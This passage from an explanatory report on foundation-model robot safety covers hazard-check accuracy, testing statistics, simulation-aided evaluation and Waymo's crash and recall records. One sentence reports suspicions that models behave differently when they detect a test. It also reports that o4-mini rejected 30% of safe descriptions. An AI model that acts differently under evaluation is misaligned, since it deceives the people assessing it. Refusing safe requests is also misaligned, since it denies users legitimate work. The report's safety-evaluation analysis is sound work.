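This comparison makes FORTRESS look better than it is, because a different embedding model did best in each test. The one that scored 97% on boats scored only 73% on the real robot. The version that scored 90% on the robot still missed 18% of the dangers. The reasoning model o4-mini caught all of them but rejected 30% of the safe descriptions. These reasoning models date from 2025 or earlier, so current ones may be more accurate, but they may still be too slow.

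FORTRESS also needs a separate monitor to raise the alarm, and it can assess only what its object detector identifies. Ganai and colleagues acknowledge that its danger zones don't move or adapt. This is a serious limitation in a hospital ward, where a patient may have moved into a corner that was empty ten seconds ago. The robot would have to recheck its stored refuges just before using them.

### Which decisions can wait

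General-purpose models can already make the decisions that come before a movement, as long as the robot can wait safely. They can judge whether to accept a request, which bottle the nurse meant and whether a patient may drink. An extra 18-second call to check whether an instruction is dangerous delays the patient's water without harming anyone. A model can also set a distance in advance and leave a fast filter to enforce it, as in the hot pan example.

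A vision-language-action model on the robot's own computer can choose grasps and correct most movements in time. It may also be able to slow the robot in time for many hazards that appear during a movement, but nobody should rely on it to meet the deadline every time. Neither kind of model is suitable for the protective stop needed when someone steps out a metre away.

The patient who reaches for the disinfectant remains a problem, because the robot has to identify what the bottle contains and act within about a second. Braking leaves the bottle within reach. A fast VLA might pull it away if its training covered something similar. Until such a model proves reliable at this, the robot should put the bottle in a closed drawer when loading it, or leave it behind.

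## How much testing a safety claim needs and what deployed robots have shown

A hospital can test whether a fast VLA reliably pulls disinfectant away from a patient's hand, but the number of tests it needs depends on how rare failures have to be. Researchers who base assurance on measured risk need the most tests, because measurement is their main evidence. Supporters of an independent safety layer hope to need far fewer, because they can prove part of their claim.

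### The rule of three

Suppose a robot fails with probability p in each trial, and the trials are independent. The chance of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which such a perfect run would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n.

By the statistical rule of three, if a hospital's robot makes 300 deliveries without an accident, the hospital can be 95% confident that the robot's accident rate is below about one in 100 deliveries.

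The same rule applies to operating time. If harmful failures occur at a rate of λ per hour, the chance of none in T hours is e^(−λT). Setting this to 0.05 gives an upper limit of λ ≈ 3/T at 95% confidence. To show that a robot causes less than one harmful failure per million hours, a company therefore needs three million hours without one. That would take one robot 342 years of nonstop running, or a thousand robots 125 days. Performance level d sets the same limit for a protective stop, but engineers can calculate that rate from the failure rates of its parts.

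Three million hours of testing is enough only if the robot has no harmful failures. If it has one, the company would need about 4.7 million hours in total. A robot that just meets the target, with one harmful failure per million hours, has a 5% chance of completing three million hours without one, compared with 74% for a robot ten times as safe.

### What twenty trials can show

Researchers who test robot models usually run far fewer trials. *PhAIL* (2026) surveyed 13 papers from 2023 to 2025 that tested VLAs on real robots. They typically ran 10 to 20 trials per condition, and none reported confidence intervals. The survey separately lists one recent study as a counter-example, with 50 real trials per condition. Even 50 trials without a failure would be consistent with a failure rate of nearly 6%.

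GPT-6 Astra's 19 successes in 20 tries at putting a red block in a bowl are a good example. The observed rate is 95%, but the exact 95% confidence interval runs from 75% to 99.9%. The lower end is the success rate q at which 19 or more successes would occur only 2.5% of the time:

20q¹⁹(1 − q) + q²⁰ = 0.025, which gives q ≈ 0.751.

If those 20 tries had been deliveries on the ward, the robot could be failing anywhere from about once to 124 times a day.

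Small samples also make it hard to tell which of two models is better. If one succeeds in 12 of 20 trials and another in 14, the difference could easily be due to chance. *RoboLab* (2026), a simulated benchmark, recommends at least 100 trials per task to detect differences of less than ten percentage points. Near a 50% success rate, the margin of error is about ten points with 100 trials and 30 points with ten.

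*Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026) gives the same figure of 100 real trials and adds that support for claims about new objects depends on the number of objects tested, not the number of trials. A thousand deliveries of the same ten bottles would therefore provide little evidence of how well a robot would deliver an eleventh.

Stopping early can also make a result misleading. If researchers calculate an ordinary confidence interval after every trial and stop when it looks good, the interval will contain the true rate less often than its stated confidence level. *Sim-to-Real Betting on the E-Process* (Chen and Weng, 2026) describes intervals that stay valid whenever testing stops and that use simulators to reduce the number of real trials needed, although its examples are synthetic.

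### Why foundation models are harder to test

These calculations assume that the test cases resemble the cases the robot will meet in use. This is hard to check for a foundation model because developers rarely publish all of its training data. If that data included the test kitchen, or many kitchens like it, a good result there is weaker evidence of how the robot will perform in an unfamiliar kitchen. Models may also behave differently when they detect a test, as Sun and colleagues suspected when they measured refusals on robot arms.

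Failures are also hard to predict. To test conventional software, engineers divide the possible inputs into groups that the program treats alike and try a few from each. For the ward robot's 1.22 m braking rule, they would test distances just above and just below the limit. Nobody knows the corresponding groups for a foundation model, and its failures don't match what people find difficult. Henry Liu, who leads the University of Michigan's transport test centre, estimates that in about 95% of the cases where a driverless car has an accident or gives up control, a person would find the situation routine (Zipper, 2026, *We Still Don’t Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers*).

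**Every update weakens the earlier evidence.** GPT-6.2 Astra followed GPT-6 Astra within about two months. A company would need about 2,050 robots running nonstop to collect three million hours in that time, and the result would apply to a model it was about to replace. Phil Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, told Zipper that driverless-car companies should "reset the odometer" after major updates.

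Most updates probably change little of the robot's behaviour, so repeating every test after each one seems too strict. But nobody can say in advance how much of the old evidence still applies. A new model needn't invalidate tests of an independent safety layer, but the hospital would have to repeat any test of whether the model recognises disinfectant.

### Adding simulation to real trials

Simulated trials are cheap, but a simulator can be wrong in ways that more simulation won't reveal. Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, correct for this with a method called SureSim. They draw test scenes at random, run the robot in n of them both in reality and in simulation, and run N more in simulation only. If Y_i is the real score in scene i and f_i the simulated one, the simplest version of the estimate is

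(1/n) Σ (Y_i − f_i) + (1/N) Σ f_j,

where the first sum covers the paired scenes and the second covers the extra simulations. The first term estimates the simulator's bias and the second gives its average score. On average the simulated parts cancel, so the estimate is unbiased even if the simulator is poor. A confidence interval then accounts for the uncertainty in both terms.

Suppose the ward robot succeeds in 80% of 60 real deliveries and in 90% of simulated copies of those deliveries. The simulator overestimates the success rate by ten percentage points. If the robot then succeeds in 88% of 2,000 further simulated deliveries, subtracting those ten points gives a corrected estimate of 78%.

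Badithela and colleagues tested the method on a real arm that picked up objects, mostly toy kitchen items, and scored partial successes between 0 and 1. For a policy trained on a single task, 60 real trials alone gave a 90% confidence interval 18.7 points wide. Adding 700 simulations narrowed it to 16 points, which reduced the number of real trials needed by more than 25%. Real and simulated scores had a correlation of 0.72. For π0, a VLA, the correlation was 0.59 and the reduction was just over 20%. In a third test, the correlation was close to zero and the simulations did not reduce the number needed.

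Cutting the number of trials by a quarter is useful, but a rate of one failure in a million hours is still impractical to demonstrate. The number of paired trials limits how narrow the interval can get, however many simulations the team adds. The paired trials can also miss a rare failure. If the ward robot hurts someone in one delivery in 1,000 for a reason the simulator leaves out, there is a 94% chance that 60 real deliveries will include no such case.

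*Beyond Binary Success* (2026) uses the same kind of correction with simulated scenes reconstructed from real ones. Researchers are also trying video world models as simulators. *Physical AI* describes a study of a simulator based on Google's video model Veo. The study checked the simulator's predictions about eight versions of a policy, including predictions of safety violations, against more than 1,600 real trials, far more than most papers run to test the robot itself.

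### The record of driverless cars

Driverless cars provide by far the most field evidence on robots that work among the public. Waymo, the company with the most data, reports driving 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026. It compares its crashes with those average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas.

The table gives the crash counts implied by Waymo's published percentages. The 95% intervals use the same kind of calculation as the rule of three and treat the human crash rate as exact.

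| Crashes with | Waymo | Expected with human drivers | Reduction | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% | 85–99% |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% | 77–85% |
| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% | 79–85% |

Injury crashes involving pedestrians fell by 93%, from an expected 93 to 7. All these counts include crashes that were another driver's fault.

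Waymo's own researchers published an earlier version of this comparison, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), in a peer-reviewed journal. It covered 56.7 million miles. The study's main finding was 85% fewer suspected serious injuries, according to eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good*.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an independent group funded by US insurers, reached a similar conclusion after examining about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (IIHS, 2026) reports 81% fewer injury crashes than human drivers had and 68% fewer crashes of the kind people normally report to the police. The 68% figure varied by city, from 76% fewer in Phoenix to 35% fewer in San Francisco and 4% more in Austin, where the sample was small.

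### Objections to the comparison

Critics point out that many of the cars are empty, so there is nobody inside to hurt. Koopman estimates that about half of Waymo's California miles are driven without passengers. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, studied crashes from all US operators and found that empty cars account for about 42% of the apparent gap in how often a crash injures someone. But airbags deploy whether or not anyone is on board, and Waymo's airbag crashes fell by as much as its injury crashes, so empty cars can explain only part of the improvement.

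Liu objects that Waymo has driven mostly on streets with speed limits of 35 miles per hour or less. Waymo partly answers this by leaving freeways out of the human benchmark and weighting it towards the areas where its cars drive most. But Waymo can't adjust the benchmark for the time of day. The benchmark also includes drunk and distracted drivers, so it doesn't show how the cars compare with a careful human driver.

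The objection about deaths is stronger. Americans drive about 80 million miles for every road death. By the rule of three, showing a lower rate would take about 240 million miles without a death. Zipper reports that Waymo's cars were in two fatal crashes in their first 127 million miles, though they were not directly responsible for either. Two crashes are consistent with a true rate from one per 18 million miles to one per 524 million. Waymo agrees that it has not driven enough to draw conclusions about deaths alone, and Koopman estimates that about 2 billion miles would be enough.

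Waymo's figures also pool many software versions, so the 95% reduction does not measure the software now on the road. The company argues, correctly, that splitting the data by version would leave too few crashes in each part.

Other companies' cars could be much less safe. US regulators require companies to report crashes but not miles, and Waymo is the only company that publishes its driverless mileage, according to Axios' *Autonomous vehicles' blind spot* (2026). *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of an open-source driving system in simulation and on a track. The system crashed about once every 330 miles, roughly 1,000 times as often as human drivers do.

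### Recalls without crashes

Waymo's most serious regulatory trouble in 2026 has come from behaviour that rarely shows up in crash counts. In June it recalled over 3,800 cars that might drive into closed freeway construction zones (Dent, 2026, *Waymo recalls over 3,800 robotaxis that might drive onto closed freeways*). The problem continued, and Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, counts eight incidents with closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November, none with a collision or an injury.

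California banned Waymo from its freeways starting 11 November, citing an "imminent hazard to public safety" (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). Waymo then stopped its freeway trips nationwide. By the end of the month it had issued two more recalls, each covering all 4,488 of its cars. One concerned closed lanes, and the other concerned cars that did not stay stopped when police signalled by hand.

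Waymo recalled its software in December 2025 because its cars had driven past stopped school buses whose red lights were flashing. In November 2026 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) opened an inquiry into whether the fix had worked. The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query* quotes the agency's finding that most of the reported incidents happened after Waymo had fully installed the new software.

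These are failures to recognise semantic hazards. A car can avoid hitting anything and still misread a police officer's raised hand, a row of cones or a bus's stop arm. Cars that drove millions of miles with few injuries still made such errors, and at least one attempt to correct them seems to have failed. This is a reason to record the ward robot's near misses and wrong deliveries as well as any injuries it causes.

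### Why the result doesn't carry over to a ward

Waymo's crash figures measure the whole system, not just its learned models. Large neural networks interpret the sensor data and propose paths, and Waymo has described a separate on-board layer that checks those paths before the car follows them. The cars carry lidar and radar as well as cameras, and they can ask remote staff for help in unusual situations. The figures show that a robot with learned models at its core can be safer than people at a hard task, but not how much the models, the checks or the remote staff each contribute to that safety.

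Roads are also more orderly than wards, with lanes, signals and detailed maps, and people mostly stay out of the way of cars. A car should never touch anyone, so any contact is a failure that sensors can record. The ward robot has to hand cups to people and reach across beds, and a delivery can go badly wrong without any unusual contact, for example when the cup contains disinfectant.

Stopping or pulling over is usually a safe fallback for a car, but not always. In October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian, who landed under a robotaxi from Cruise, which has since closed. Zipper describes how the robotaxi then rolled 20 feet to the kerb, dragging the pedestrian. Pulling over caused harm here because the system did not take account of the person under the car.

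Hospital wards also lack a human benchmark for robot safety. Police reports and traffic surveys give the number of crashes per million miles for human drivers, but no comparable figure exists for injuries per million cups of water that nurses deliver. A hospital would have to measure its own staff before it could call a robot safer than they are.

Collecting the data is feasible in principle. At an average of 15 miles per hour, Waymo's 271.3 million miles took about 18 million hours, which a thousand ward robots would match in about two years. But patients on those wards would bear the risk before the company knew how large it was. Waymo began with safety drivers in its cars, and a hospital robot would need a similar period with a person close enough to intervene.

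### Humanoids, warehouse robots and surgical robots

Humanoids have much less operating experience. Rachman and colleagues put shipments at about 2,500 in 2024 and a projected 82,000 in 2026. Shipments are a poor measure of experience, because a robot may spend its time in a laboratory or a fenced-off part of a factory. Cass, the data supplier's representative whom Koetsier interviewed, thinks humanoid makers' systems for learning from failures in use are about a decade behind those of driverless-car companies.

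Most public information about humanoid accidents comes from videos, news reports and lawsuits. In November 2025 a former safety engineer at Figure, the company behind Helix, alleged in a lawsuit that its robots were strong enough to fracture a skull and that one had cut a gash in a steel refrigerator door during a malfunction. Figure disputes the allegations. People outside the companies can use reports like these to identify hazards, but not to calculate an injury rate, because they don't know how many hours the robots have worked.

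Warehouse robots are far more common. Amazon said in mid-2025 that it had deployed its millionth. Many of them carry shelves around areas that people normally stay out of, so their safety record is better evidence of how well fences work than of how safely robots work beside people. Larry Layne, of the US National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health, counted 41 robot-related deaths in American workplaces from 1992 to 2017, most of them involving stationary robots. Almost all of the robots were conventional machines, and the deaths show that robots can kill even in workplaces with trained staff and established standards.

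Surgeons have long used robots and have performed millions of operations with them. They ordinarily steer the robots themselves, so the record of autonomous surgery is very short. Homa Alemzadeh and colleagues found 144 deaths and 1,391 injuries in reports to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) about robotic surgery from 2000 to 2013. The reports often don't establish whether the robot, the surgeon or the patient's illness was the cause.

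The best-known test of a learned policy in surgery used SRT-H, a system from researchers at Johns Hopkins University and Stanford. One network looks at the camera images and chooses the next step in words, such as placing a clip, and a second turns those words into motion. In 2025 the team reported that the system had clipped and cut the duct and artery of eight pig gallbladders without human intervention, succeeding every time. The organs were outside the body, so there was no bleeding, breathing or patient to injure. With eight successes in eight attempts, the true failure rate could be as high as 31%, at 95% confidence. The result is an impressive demonstration of skill but very weak evidence of safety, and the same would apply to any successor tested on a handful of organs or animals.

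Who has to report an injury depends on who is hurt and what kind of product the robot is. US employers must report a worker's death within eight hours, and a hospital admission, an amputation or the loss of an eye within 24 hours. Makers of medical devices must report deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions to the FDA, and hospitals have their own reporting duties. Makers of consumer products must report defects that could create a substantial hazard. None of these rules requires a company to publish its robots' operating hours or state whether a foundation model was in control, so nobody can calculate an injury rate for foundation-model robots from the reports.

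An accident with the ward robot might not be covered by any of these reporting rules. If the robot knocks over a patient while fetching water, the injured person isn't a worker, the FDA might not class the robot as a medical device, and a robot sold only to hospitals isn't a consumer product. Some states require hospitals to report serious harm to patients. In other states, the only record of the accident might be in the hospital's own files.
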